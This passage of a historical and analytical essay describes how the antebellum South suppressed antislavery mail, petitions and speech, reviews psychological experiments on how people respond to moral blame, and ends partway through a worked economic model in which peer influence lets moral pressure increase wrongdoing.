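In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society sent more than 100,000 newspapers and tracts to white Southerners, many of them ministers, businessmen and public officials who had not asked for them, according to Literary Hub's *Racists politicized the US postal system when they burned abolitionist literature*. The steamship *Columbia* brought a shipment to Charleston on 29 July. The postmaster, Alfred Huger, set the tracts aside because he feared a mob would attack the mail if he delivered them, as the historian Richard John explains in Bunk's *How Much Is Too Much*. That night a vigilance society called the Lynch Men broke into the post office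 and took the tracts. The next evening about three thousand people gathered to watch them burn, along with effigies of leading abolitionists.

Huger had asked the postmaster general, Amos Kendall, for instructions. Kendall replied that local circumstances could excuse him from delivering such mail, according to elektratig's *Assorting Mail* (2009), which follows the historian Lacy Ford. In December President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for "severe penalties" to stop the mailings, according to Library of America's *From American Antislavery Writings* (2016). Congress did not pass them and in 1836 made it an offense for postmasters to hold back mail unlawfully, but Southern postmasters kept doing so.

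The society had addressed the tracts to white people, and most slaves could not read, but officials called the tracts incitement to slave revolt. Suppressing them kept white Southerners from reading an argument meant for them. The suppression was still going on in 1849. *Ablaze* (2022) describes how a mob in Pendleton, South Carolina, attacked the post office that year and burned antislavery mail on the village green. William Brisbane, who wrote the mailed leaflets, was a former South Carolina slaveholder who had moved north.

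### The gag rules and Calhoun's case against concession

After failing to reach the South by mail, the society organized petitions asking Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, where it clearly had the power to legislate. A House committee counted 176 petitions with about 34,000 signatures in the first session, while abolitionists claimed two or three times as many signatures. The House responded with the "gag rules," whose history Jenkins and Stewart (2003) trace in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*.

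| Date | Sponsor | Effect on antislavery petitions | House vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1836 | Henry Pinckney, South Carolina | Set aside without printing, referral or further action | 117–68 |
| 18 January 1837 | Albert Hawes, Kentucky | Same rule renewed | 129–69 |
| 21 December 1837 | John Patton, Virginia | Same, now also covering slavery in the territories | 122–74 |
| December 1838 | Charles Atherton, New Hampshire | Same, with a declaration that Congress had no power to act | 126–78 |
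| 28 January 1840 | William Cost Johnson, Maryland | House refuses to receive them at all | 114–108 |
| 3 December 1844 | John Quincy Adams, Massachusetts | Gag repealed | 108–80 |

Some other South Carolina members thought even Pinckney's rule was too mild. They wanted the House to refuse the petitions outright, and they called him a "traitor" for sending them to a committee. He lost his seat that October.

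Calhoun took the same hard line in the Senate. In March 1836 he moved to have the Senate refuse to receive antislavery petitions, and he lost 36 to 10. The Senate instead adopted James Buchanan's method of receiving each petition and immediately rejecting its request. Calhoun thought that by receiving a petition, the Senate admitted that Congress might consider it, and that this would lead to a committee and eventually to abolition. He told the Senate in 1837 that slaveholders had to "meet the enemy on the frontier."

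His claim that debate makes even a secure right doubtful was at least partly true of slavery. Mere talk of abolition could lower the price of slaves, as Goode had warned in Virginia. Slaveholders also needed their neighbors to ride in slave patrols and return runaways, and people are less willing to do this if they think slavery is open to question.

Calhoun also worried about who would hear the debate. In an 1836 speech reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *The Petition Controversy*, he said he feared that arguments in Congress would force Southern newspapers to discuss slavery "in the very presence of the slaves." He did not fear the abolitionists' pamphlets, he said, because the South would keep them out. A year later he warned that abolitionists had taken over Northern pulpits, schools and much of the press, and would teach the next generation to hate the South.

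But his principle can be used to defend a false claim as easily as a true one. Someone who refuses to discuss a right because discussion might make it doubtful cannot find out whether the doubts are correct. If slavery was the positive good Calhoun said it was, he had less reason to fear debating it.

Calhoun's claim that each concession invites the next is weaker. Virginia's House went from referring a Quaker petition to debating emancipation within weeks, but it stopped there, and Virginia kept slavery for another three decades. The Senate received and rejected petitions for years without taking the steps Calhoun predicted. Each step needed a new majority, and a senator who had voted to receive a petition could still vote against granting it.

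The gag rules were also poor strategy in Congress. Senator Silas Wright of New York warned in 1836 that refusing petitions would let abolitionists pose as victims and win public sympathy. Jenkins and Stewart (2019), in *Causal inference and American political development*, conclude that the policy did backfire once Northerners saw it as an attack on their own right to petition. In an earlier paper, they estimate that the gag lost about twenty supporters in the House because of the stricter rule of 1840. The American Anti-Slavery Society grew from some 400 chapters in 1835 to 1,350 in 1838, though it was already growing quickly before the first gag rule. Slaveholders gained little from the rules, since Congress was nowhere near abolishing slavery even in the capital.

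Calhoun may have thought the fight over petitions was worth its drawbacks. He told the Senate that all the South needed was "concert," meaning united action across party lines. The fight made every Southern congressman reveal his position, and Pinckney's defeat showed what could happen to one who compromised.

### State laws on writing, reading and freedom

Southern legislatures had more power over speech than Congress, because the First Amendment did not yet bind the states. They had begun using that power before Turner's revolt. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black clothes dealer in Boston, published an *Appeal* that urged slaves to resist, and copies soon turned up in Southern ports. That December Georgia made it a capital crime to circulate writings that incited slaves to revolt. In March 1830 Louisiana set a penalty of death or life at hard labor for publishing anything that tended to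 make free Black people discontented or slaves insubordinate.

The same legislatures restricted teaching. Georgia's 1829 law made it a crime to teach any Black person, slave or free, to read or write. In Louisiana, teaching a slave to read could bring up to a year in prison. North Carolina passed its law in the session of 1830–31 on the grounds that literacy tended to "excite dissatisfaction" in slaves' minds. The law fined white teachers $100 to $200 and allowed Black teachers to be whipped, but permitted lessons in arithmetic. In April 1831, Virginia banned meetings to teach free Black people and barred white people from teaching slaves for pay. South Carolina passed a broader ban in 1834. Berry told the Virginia House in 1832 that the state had closed every route by which light could reach slaves' minds, and that all that remained was to destroy their ability to see it.

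Later laws directly restricted what white people could say about slavery. In 1836 Virginia made it a crime for agents of abolition societies to enter the state and deny that masters had a right to their slaves. The law also required postmasters to report abolitionist papers to a justice of the peace, who could have them burned. By 1849 any free person who denied that right in speech or writing faced up to a year in jail and a $500 fine. Moore had come close to denying it on the floor of the House in 1832. Courts did not always enforce these laws. A grand jury in Loudoun County charged the Quaker writer Samuel Janney over an antislavery article, but the court dismissed the case.

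Legislatures also made it harder for owners who doubted slavery to free their slaves. Virginia had let owners do so without special permission since 1782, and many did, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Abolition in Post-Revolution Virginia*. But an 1806 law required anyone freed after that to leave the state within a year. South Carolina went further, allowing only its legislature to free a slave from 1820. In 1841 it also voided wills that sent slaves elsewhere to be freed.

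### Churches, employers and mobs

Northern and Southern members of the national churches met regularly, so a Southern minister might have to listen to Northern critics he could not easily dismiss as outsiders. The Presbyterians split in 1837 into Old School and New School branches, mainly over doctrine and church government, though slavery deepened the quarrel. Both branches lost most of their Southern members, the New School in 1857 and the Old School in 1861.

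Slavery was the direct cause of the other two splits. In 1844 the Methodists' national conference told Bishop James Andrew of Georgia, who had acquired slaves by bequest and marriage, to stop acting as bishop while he still had them. Southern Methodists organized their own church in 1845. Southern Baptists formed a separate convention the same year, after the Baptists' national mission board said it would not appoint a slaveholder as a missionary. After the splits, Southern Methodists and Baptists seldom heard Northern members of their own denomination call slavery a sin. In 1858 the Southern Methodist church repealed its old rule against buying and selling slaves.

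Employers and mobs punished individual critics of slavery. In 1835 a vigilance committee in Nashville gave Amos Dresser, a divinity student who was selling Bibles, twenty lashes for carrying antislavery papers. The University of North Carolina dismissed Benjamin Hedrick, a chemistry professor, in 1856 after he said he would vote for the Republican candidate for president. A committee in Lexington, Kentucky, shipped Cassius Clay's antislavery press to Ohio in 1845. Clay still ran for governor in 1851 and spoke against slavery across the state, winning fewer than 4,000 votes, according to VQR. Critics could speak out for longer in Kentucky than in South Carolina, but they persuaded few voters.

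Some of the ablest critics of slavery left the South. James Birney, a Kentucky-born lawyer who had owned a plantation in Alabama, freed his remaining slaves in 1834 and planned an antislavery newspaper in Danville, Kentucky. His neighbors threatened him and his printer sold his business, so Birney published the paper in Ohio, where a Cincinnati mob wrecked his press in 1836. He later ran for president twice for the antislavery Liberty Party. Sarah and Angelina Grimké, daughters of a slaveholding judge in Charleston, had moved to Philadelphia in the 1820s. When Angelina wrote an *Appeal to the Christian Women of the South* in 1836, people in Charleston burned copies, and the mayor warned her family that the police would arrest her if she came home. Birney and the Grimkés were persuasive in the North because they knew slavery firsthand, but their departure made white opinion in Kentucky and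 South Carolina more uniform.

Hinton Helper of North Carolina wrote *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857) for white Southerners who owned no slaves, using census figures to argue that slavery kept them poor. He had little sympathy for Black people and wanted them out of the country, so slaveholders could hardly dismiss his argument as sentimental. His intended readers made up most of the South's white voters, and Southern authorities treated the book as incendiary. In 1860, North Carolina convicted a minister, Daniel Worth, of circulating it, and he fled north while appealing his one-year sentence. In Congress, Southern members spent eight weeks blocking John Sherman of Ohio from becoming Speaker of the House because he had endorsed a plan to distribute a shortened edition.

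### Silence and private belief

A planter who said nothing in 1855 might have been convinced that slavery was right or afraid of his neighbors. VQR's reviewer, drawing on Freehling's work, believes that most white Southerners never came to see slavery as anything better than a necessary evil. That may be true, but we can't tell from the planter's silence.

Manumission records are useful because freeing a slave cost an owner money. The wave that followed Virginia's 1782 law suggests that many owners had been waiting for permission to free slaves. The small number of manumissions in 1860 is harder to interpret, since by then many owners could not legally free anyone. Not every manumission expressed a moral objection to slavery. Some owners freed their own children, and others let slaves buy their freedom.

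Wills are weaker evidence, because the heirs bore the cost. They can also contradict each other, so a historian who finds only one may misjudge its author. John Randolph of Roanoke, a Virginia congressman, wrote in his 1821 will that he freed all his slaves, "heartily regretting" that he had ever owned one. In an 1832 will he freed none of them and ordered most of them sold. He rejected the later will on his deathbed in 1833, but his family fought over the wills until 1845, when a court upheld the earlier one and his 383 slaves went free.

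Diaries and private letters are often the best evidence of doubt, since their writers had less reason to please the public. Floyd wrote in his diary that he wanted a law for gradual abolition, but he did not ask for one in his message to the legislature. In 1856 the army officer Robert E. Lee wrote to his wife that slavery was a "moral & political evil," but in the same letter he criticized abolitionists and said that emancipation should wait for God. Mary Chesnut, a South Carolina senator's wife, was eight years old at the time of Turner's revolt and grew up hearing mostly one side, but in March 1861 she asked in her diary whether it was a sin to think slavery a curse.

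## What people do when blamed for something they gain from

Psychologists have run many experiments in which they accuse people of doing something wrong and measure how they react. Historians cannot do the same for a planter who read an antislavery tract. The participants in these experiments are mostly students and volunteers, and they are accused of milder offenses than owning slaves, such as eating meat or keeping money instead of giving it to charity.

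A person blamed for something he gains from can give it up or attack the critic. He can also decide that it isn't wrong, that it does little harm, or that its victims don't matter much. Some people do none of these things and live with the discomfort, as Washington seems to have done in 1786.

### Dissonance and moral disengagement

The psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, thought of the discomfort of dissonance as a drive, like hunger or thirst, that people act to relieve. Elliot Aronson later argued that the theory's predictions are clearest when people have done something that conflicts with their view of themselves as good and competent.

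Meat eating is now a standard example. Bastian and Loughnan (2017), in *Resolving the meat-paradox*, point out that most people eat meat, yet most meat eaters find animal suffering upsetting. On their account, a meat eater feels dissonance only if he believes that animals can suffer, that his eating harms them, that he could choose otherwise, and that this reflects badly on him. Someone who believes all of this has a strong reason to stop, but he can also relieve the discomfort by rejecting any one of these beliefs and keep eating meat.

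Defenders of slavery had similar ways out, and between them they used all of these.

| Response | Among meat eaters | Among defenders of slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that the practice is wrong | Eating meat is not a moral question | God approved slavery (Stringfellow) |
| Play down the harm | Farms treat animals humanely | No "merrier being" exists than the slave (Dew) |
| Deny responsibility | Humans are natural carnivores | Others introduced slavery (Dew) |
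| Devalue the victim | Food animals feel little | Black people are a separate creation (Nott) |
| Attack the critic | Vegetarians are self-righteous | The North treats its own workers worse (Fitzhugh) |

People can change their beliefs about victims in ways that suit them. In one experiment that Bastian and Loughnan describe, people who learned that an unfamiliar animal was food thought it less able to suffer. In other studies, researchers asked people for three reasons why eating meat is acceptable. Between 17 and 23 percent of the answers were that it is natural, and 10 to 12 percent were that it is normal. When people see a practice as natural and normal, they hardly feel that they are choosing it.

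Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes much of the same behavior but starts from a different question. Bandura thought that people usually refrain from harm because they would condemn themselves for it, and he asked how they manage to do harm without this self-condemnation. They can give the act a worthy purpose or a mild name, or compare it with something worse, as Calhoun did when he set the old slave beside the European pauper. They can say they were following orders, treat their own part as too small to matter, or avoid looking at the consequences. They can also regard the victims as less than human or blame them for the harm.

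In dissonance theory, people feel discomfort first and then make an excuse to relieve it, whereas in Bandura's theory a person with an excuse ready may never feel any discomfort. This difference matters when people inherit a practice from their parents. Bastian and Loughnan argue that excuses turn into habits and then into social norms, which keep later members of a society from noticing the moral conflict. A planter's son who grew up on Calhoun's arguments for slavery might never have felt the discomfort that Jefferson did.

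People can also protect a good opinion of themselves by forgetting. Bastian's *Changing Ethically Troublesome Behavior* describes an experiment in which people cheated on a puzzle for money when nobody could catch them. Afterward they thought they were as honest as people who had no chance to cheat. In another experiment, people who cheated remembered less of an honor code they had read at the start.

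### A large test of dissonance theory

Much of the evidence for dissonance theory comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Someone who writes it freely should feel more dissonance than someone following instructions, because he cannot tell himself that he had no choice. He should therefore move his opinion further toward the essay. A well-known experiment of 1983 found this pattern with only ten students in each group. The effect was implausibly large, with a *d* of 2.40. (*d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. In social psychology it is typically below 0.5.)

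Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Freedom to choose made no significant difference. But people who had argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who had written about something neutral.

The researchers interpret this result differently. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that the difference between the two kinds of essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, while Vaidis questions whether this type of experiment provides robust evidence for dissonance at all. Vaidis's doubt seems justified, because someone who thinks up arguments for a position may find a few of them convincing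 without feeling any discomfort. Either way, writing long defenses of slavery may have helped to convince men like Dew and Harper of what they wrote.

### Blaming meat eaters

*The cost of attributing moral blame* (Shulman, Shnitzer-Akuka and Reifen-Tagar, 2021) reports three experiments in Israel that tested the effect of blame. Meat eaters read a flyer about the suffering of animals on factory farms. One version was titled "Eating meat is a violent act" and opened by treating readers as people who knowingly supported the industry. Another was titled "What does the meat industry have to hide?" and opened with the industry's efforts to conceal its farms, which absolved readers of blame for what they hadn't known. The rest of the text was identical.

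In the first experiment, readers who got the blaming flyer were less favorable to veganism than the absolved group and less willing to take steps such as trying a meatless Monday. They rated humans as more superior to animals (3.88 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale) and were less inclined to see veganism as a moral question. They did not agree more strongly that eating meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice. Both groups remembered the facts in the flyer about equally well, so the blamed readers had apparently not just stopped paying attention.

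The second experiment was the largest, and it found no significant differences on any measure. Its participants did not rate the blaming flyer as significantly more blaming than the absolving one, so the experiment may not have tested blame. They were older and more conservative than the first group, and a survey company paid them. Shulman and her colleagues found that age, gender and politics did not change the flyers' effect.

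For the third experiment, the researchers went back to recruiting through social media and a college campus, and the effect returned. Readers of the blaming flyer were less inclined to treat veganism as a moral question. They also felt more pressured by the flyer and less confident that they could change their diet. But unlike the blamed readers in the first experiment, they did not rate humans as more superior to animals.

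| Experiment | Participants | Support for veganism, 1–10 (blamed / absolved) | Willingness to change, 1–10 (blamed / absolved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 301 | 4.16 / 5.00 | 3.77 / 4.65 |
| Second | 689 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Third | 316 | 4.56 / 5.22 | 3.87 / 4.67 |

Across all three experiments combined, the effects were small, with a *d* of 0.20 for support and 0.18 for willingness to change. A *d* of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen absolved reader would be more favorable to veganism than a randomly chosen blamed reader about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

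The second and third experiments also had a group that read a neutral version of the flyer. In the third, blamed readers were less willing to change than those who read the neutral version (3.87 against 4.45), which suggests that blame itself reduced willingness to change. But this result depends on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. Using this test was legitimate because they had announced it in advance, but the difference would not have been statistically significant under the stricter test they used in the first experiment. The difference in support for veganism between the two groups was not significant even with the one-tailed test.

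These experiments also can't show whether blame hardened anyone's attitudes, because every participant read about animal suffering and nobody's attitudes were measured beforehand. The blaming flyer may have made readers fonder of meat, or it may have made them less fond of it, but by a smaller amount than the absolving flyer did. Only in the first case would the critics have done better to say nothing.

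### Critics from outside, and critics who seem superior

Most abolitionists were outsiders to the South, and people tend to reject criticism of their group when it comes from outside. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. In a typical study, Australians hear a criticism of Australia from either a fellow Australian or a British person. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2024) review this work in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* and report that people reject outside criticism regardless of its quality, mainly because they suspect the critic's motives.

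People who are blamed sometimes suspect their critics of wanting to look morally superior. Research has found that meat eaters speak worse of vegetarians after imagining vegetarians judging them. Even if a vegetarian says nothing, her diet implies that other people could do better. A Quaker who refused to own slaves may have had the same effect on his neighbors.

Rösler and colleagues tested whether criticism works better when critics explain themselves. In the first of two experiments, 44 Dutch participants repeatedly divided an imaginary €20 between themselves and a charity. All of them had said beforehand that giving to people in need was important to them. When they kept too much, they received a one-word verdict on their character, such as "uncooperative." They believed it came from someone whose general approach to sharing money was either similar to or different from their own. Some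 critics added that they wanted to help by reminding participants what they had said about charity. Others added, "I seem to be a better person than you are."

When critics gave no reason, participants rated outsiders' intentions about three-quarters of a point worse than insiders' on a seven-point scale, but rated their verdicts only 0.16 of a point less fair. When critics stated their intentions, participants did not rate outsiders and insiders significantly differently. They rated the intentions of critics who offered help almost two points better than those of critics who claimed superiority, but rated their verdicts only a quarter of a point fairer.

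Stating good intentions therefore improved people's opinion of the critic much more than their opinion of the criticism. Even after critics explained their intentions, the average fairness rating was only about 2.3 out of 7. The experiment was small, with just 15 people in the group that heard no intentions, and Rösler and colleagues could not show that explaining intentions reduced outsiders' disadvantage in fairness ratings. The two kinds of explanation were also not equally realistic, since few reformers begin by saying they are better than their audience.

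Other studies in the review suggest that people are less hostile to outsiders who admit to having the same fault, and to outside criticism that members of their own group endorse. Former slaveholders such as Birney and Brisbane could admit the fault and endorse the criticism as members of the group, but they had left the South by the time they were writing for abolitionists.

### Reminders of a group's crimes

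Abolitionists blamed the South as a region as well as individual slaveholders. Psychologists have studied collective blame mostly by reminding people of crimes their nation committed, often before they were born.

Hirschberger (2018), in *Collective Trauma and the Social Construction of Meaning*, describes people who respond to their group's crime by denying it, playing down the group's guilt, or insisting on moving on from the past. Others accept responsibility, and some of them then stop identifying with the group. Li, Leidner and colleagues (2022), in *From Threat to Challenge*, conclude that defensive reactions are more common than guilt and attempts at repair. They suggest that reactions depend partly on whether people think the crime reveals what their group is like or see it as something the group did and can put right. Garrison called slaveholding a sin, which slaveholders could take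 as a judgment of what they were or as a wrong they could repent of.

Guilt might also lead people to think less of the victims. Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) reported this in three experiments in *Not quite human*. They measured infrahumanization, a subtle form of dehumanization in which people credit another group with fewer of the emotions they consider uniquely human, such as remorse or hope. In one experiment, participants read a story in which many aliens died and humans either were or were not responsible. The other two dealt with British people and Aboriginal Australians, and with white Americans and Native Americans. Participants who learned that their own side had done the killing saw the victims as less human. Learning only that many victims had died did not have this effect. The participants whose side was responsible also felt more collective guilt, so devaluing the victims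 had not replaced it.

In *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) found that several samples in this work and in a similar paper on Serbs and Chileans were small, and that the key statistical result was not always significant. They then ran three experiments, each with 252 British adults. Participants read about harm to people in Lagos from climate change, or to textile workers from the fast fashion industry. One group read that British people were responsible, and another that companies or their executives were. A third group read nothing about harm.

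The texts shifted blame as intended. In the first experiment, participants who read that Britain was to blame for the harm in Lagos rated its responsibility at 63 out of 100, against 44 among those who read about oil companies. But they did not see the victims as less human. They rated people in Lagos at 53.9 for pleasant, uniquely human emotions such as hope, against 50.7 in the oil company group, a small and nonsignificant difference in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The other two experiments found no infrahumanization either, though one used 64 emotions to make the test more sensitive. Participants thought that people who had suffered harm felt worse, whoever had caused it.

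Research on German antisemitism has a similar history. Imhoff and Banse (2009), in *Ongoing Victim Suffering Increases Prejudice*, told German students that Jewish victims of the Holocaust and their descendants were still suffering. Students who believed that a machine would detect their lies then expressed more antisemitism than before, while the others expressed less. The obvious interpretation was that the students privately resented the victims but hid it when they could. The result came from only 48 people. Imhoff then won a grant to study why the effect occurred, but could not reproduce it. *In Search of Experimental Evidence for Secondary Antisemitism* (Imhoff and Messer, 2019) reports eight further studies, some with subtler measures of prejudice or less egalitarian participants. None found evidence for the effect.

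Together, these follow-ups leave little experimental support for the idea that reminders of guilt make people despise their victims. They do not rule it out, because someone who buys cheap clothes is much less directly responsible for harm than someone who kills, and a British shopper has less to justify than a man who had sold a child away from its mother. Still, a historian cannot rely on these experiments to argue that abolitionist blame made slaveholders more racist.

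### When awareness of hypocrisy improves conduct

Dissonance can also lead people to behave better. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) describes a field experiment on this at the University of California, Santa Cruz, during a drought. The researchers approached 80 women on their way from the campus pool to the showers, all of whom said they favored saving water. They asked some of the women questions that made them admit to wasting it, such as whether they always turned the shower off while soaping. They asked others to sign a flyer that urged people to take shorter showers and ended, "If I can do it, so can you!" A third group did both and a fourth did neither. A second researcher, who did not know which group each woman was in, secretly timed the showers.

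Women who had both admitted to wasting water and signed the flyer showered for an average of 220.5 seconds, compared with 301.8 seconds for those who had done neither. Their showers were about 27 percent shorter, a much larger relative difference than any in the meat experiments. But women who had done only one of the two took showers of intermediate length, not significantly different from those of either other group. In each of the three groups that the researchers had approached with a request, 14 of 20 women turned off the water while soaping, compared with 7 of 20 in the group that had done neither. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short conversation can change behavior, but weaker evidence that hypocrisy was the reason.

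The differences between groups were clearer in a related experiment. Young people who had both recorded a talk in favor of condoms and recalled times when they failed to use one were significantly more likely to buy condoms afterward than people in any other group, and 83 percent of them did so.

Nobody in these experiments accused the participants of anything. The women at the pool gave evidence against themselves by answering polite questions from a stranger who seemed to share their values. They could also put things right within minutes and with little effort. An earlier study in a campus shower room used prominent signs instead. Some people saved water, but others sabotaged the signs and took very long showers.

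Hypocrisy also requires a standard that the person already accepts. A Virginian of 1785 who owned slaves but called slavery despotism was in much the same position as the women at the pool, though he had far more to lose. Some Virginians of his generation did free their slaves. A South Carolinian of 1855 who thought slavery was a blessing was not a hypocrite for owning people. The positive-good defense therefore answered the abolitionists and also removed the inconsistency that critics could once have pointed to.

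### Backfire and lasting change

A backfire effect occurs only if criticism moves people's beliefs away from the critic's position. People can reject a criticism without this happening. The idea became popular after the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction when they read a correction of that claim.

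Later, larger studies mostly failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, who generally moved toward the facts even when the facts were awkward for their side. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found no backlash even among those who seemed most likely to show it.

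These studies are a reason for caution about claims that argument hardens opinion, but they did not test moral blame. Someone who learns that a politician misquoted a statistic can accept the correction and still think well of himself. Bastian argues that ethical appeals carry a special risk because they threaten that good opinion. If a doctor tells a man to eat less meat for his heart, the man learns that he is less healthy than he thought, but if an activist tells him to stop for the animals' sake, he learns that he may be a worse person. Bastian expects some people to respond by committing more firmly to what they were doing. That is a reasonable prediction from dissonance theory, but the experiments on blame have not yet shown it clearly.

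Researchers have fairly good evidence that moral criticism makes people defensive. People who face it often find it unfair and suspect the critic's motives, and some become less willing to do what the critic wants than they would have been after a gentler message. But the researchers measured these reactions within minutes. Someone angered by a flyer against eating meat may order the vegetable curry a month later, and a study that ended the day he read it would count the flyer as a failure.

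To show hardening in an experiment, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs before the criticism, include a group that hears none, and measure again months later. Some of the longest follow-ups in this field concern improvements in behavior. Dickerson and colleagues cite studies in which people who publicly committed themselves to saving energy used less of it for six months or more. A public commitment to a bad cause might last just as long. If so, a congressman who had defended slavery in print would have found it hard to reconsider, whatever his original reason for defending it.

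### From meat eaters to slaveholders

Of all the people in these experiments, meat eaters resemble slaveholders most closely. They gain from a practice that harms others, most of their neighbors do the same, and a large industry depends on it. But the participants had much less to lose than slaveholders did. A planter with twenty slaves stood to lose most of what he owned. A meatless Monday is a minor inconvenience, and the participants who kept the most money in Rösler's first experiment were competing for a bonus of 57 euro cents.

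A larger stake probably makes people less willing to reform. It may also make them rationalize more, because someone who won't give up a practice has to deal with the discomfort in some other way. The economist Matthew Rabin built a formal model on that idea. But someone with a lot to lose also has reasons to defend himself that have nothing to do with discomfort. Calhoun thought that admitting any doubt would endanger slavery, and he could have believed this without feeling any discomfort about slavery itself. An experiment with 57 cents at stake cannot separate these motives.

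Slaveholders also feared a revolt by the people they enslaved, a threat meat eaters don't face from animals. Li and colleagues describe research in which reminders of past danger to one's own group increased support for aggressive policies. In one Israeli study, a reminder of the Holocaust combined with criticism from allied countries had this effect even on left-wing participants, who usually favored conciliation. White Southerners who read Garrison a few months after Nat Turner's revolt also faced blame and fear together, so experiments on blame alone may underestimate how strongly they reacted.

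The participants differ from slaveholders in other ways too. Many were young, and in two of the three meat experiments most were women, while slaveholders were mostly men and mostly farmers. These differences might matter, because the effect of blame disappeared in an older and more conservative sample from the same country. However, the weak flyer may also explain that result.

Participants also faced the criticism alone and usually only once, whereas a planter heard it for thirty years among neighbors who shared his interest in rejecting it. If he could not think of a reply, he could find one in a sermon or a newspaper, and he might suffer for saying that the critics were partly right. Laboratory studies leave out nearly all of this social pressure, which may have mattered more than anything in his own mind. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed dissonance replication,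 uses evidence from military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people give up far more than a few minutes and live among others who have done the same.

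## A model in which more moral pressure produces more wrongdoing

In *Cognitive Dissonance and Social Change*, Matthew Rabin (1994) used a mathematical model to show that making people more uncomfortable about acting immorally can lead them to act immorally more often. Unlike most laboratory experiments, his model lets people who hear the same criticism influence one another's response to it.

He assumed that this discomfort makes people do less of a profitable wrong than they would if they considered only their material interest. More discomfort should then reduce wrongdoing further, but people can also relieve it by deciding that the activity is acceptable. If people's beliefs affect one another's, they may persuade each other that it is, and then they have less reason to hold back.

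Camerer and Thaler (2003) describe the model in *In Honor of Matthew Rabin*. Each person chooses how much of a dubious activity to do and forms a belief about how much is morally legitimate. He suffers dissonance if he does more than that. He also suffers psychologically if his belief differs from the average in his community. Camerer and Thaler use the example of gas-guzzling sport utility vehicles. Preaching against them makes each owner feel worse, but if the owners all come to see the cars as less bad, none of them suffers from disagreeing with his neighbors, and they may end up driving more of them. The model shows that this can happen under certain conditions, not that it usually does.

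### A worked example

The example below is illustrative and does not use Rabin's equations. It is closer to a model in *Economic Influences on Moral Values* (Östling, 2009), where people also choose their conduct and moral beliefs together, but without peer influence.

A ruler chooses how much to exploit his subjects, *x*, and how wrong he believes this is, *y*, where 0 means "not wrong at all" and 1 means "entirely wrong." He chooses both to make this total as large as possible:

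*Bx* − *x*²/2 − *myx* − (*c*/2)(*a* − *y*)²

The first two terms are his material gain. *B* is his stake, and because each further unit of exploitation gains him less, a ruler without guilt would stop at *x* = *B*. The third term is guilt, which grows with the moral pressure on him (*m*), how wrong he thinks exploitation is, and how much of it he does. The last term is the effort of deceiving himself, where *a* is what he would believe if he had nothing to excuse and *c* is how hard he finds it to believe anything else.

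His peers help to determine *a*:

*a* = (1 − *w*) + *w* × (his peers' average *y*)

If *w* is 0, he ignores his peers and starts from the view that exploitation is entirely wrong. If *w* is 0.75, their opinion makes up three-quarters of his starting point.

To find his best *x*, hold his belief fixed. One more unit of exploitation gains him *B* − *x* and costs him *my* in guilt, so he stops where the two are equal:

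*x* = *B* − *my*

Now hold his conduct fixed. Believing that exploitation is slightly less wrong saves him *mx* in guilt and costs him *c*(*a* − *y*) in self-deception. These are equal when

*y* = *a* − *mx*/*c*

If all the rulers are alike, each one's belief equals the average. Replacing *a* with (1 − *w*) + *wy* and collecting the terms in *y* gives (1 − *w*)*y* = (1 − *w*) − *mx*/*c*. Dividing by 1 − *w*, and writing *K* for *c*(1 − *w*), gives

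*y* = 1 − *mx*/*K*

Putting this into the equation for *x* gives *x* = *B* − *m* + *m*²*x*/*K*, and therefore

*x* = (*B* − *m*)/(1 − *m*²/*K*)

*K* measures how hard it is for the group as a whole to deceive itself. When *w* is 0.75, *K* is only a quarter of *c*, because each ruler who lowers his standard makes it easier for the others to lower theirs. The table uses *B* = 1 and *c* = 2.

| Moral pressure (*m*) | Exploitation, no peer influence | Believed wrongness, no peer influence | Exploitation, *w* = 0.75 | Believed wrongness, *w* = 0.75 |
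|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 |

Without peer influence, exploitation falls steadily as pressure rises. With peer influence, it falls until *m* is about 0.29, then rises back to its starting level. At *m* = 0.5 the rulers no longer think they are doing anything wrong, so further pressure of this size has no effect.

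The equations describe only the end point, but it helps to picture the rulers reaching it in rounds. Suppose pressure jumps from 0 to 0.5 while everyone still believes exploitation is entirely wrong. In the first round, each ruler cuts exploitation to 0.57, as he would without peers, and lowers his belief that it is wrong to 0.86. To a critic who looked only at this round, the pressure would seem to have worked. In the next round, each ruler finds that his peers have lowered their belief too, so he lowers his further. With these numbers, belief falls by a seventh each round. Exploitation is back up to 0.77 after five rounds and 0.89 after ten.

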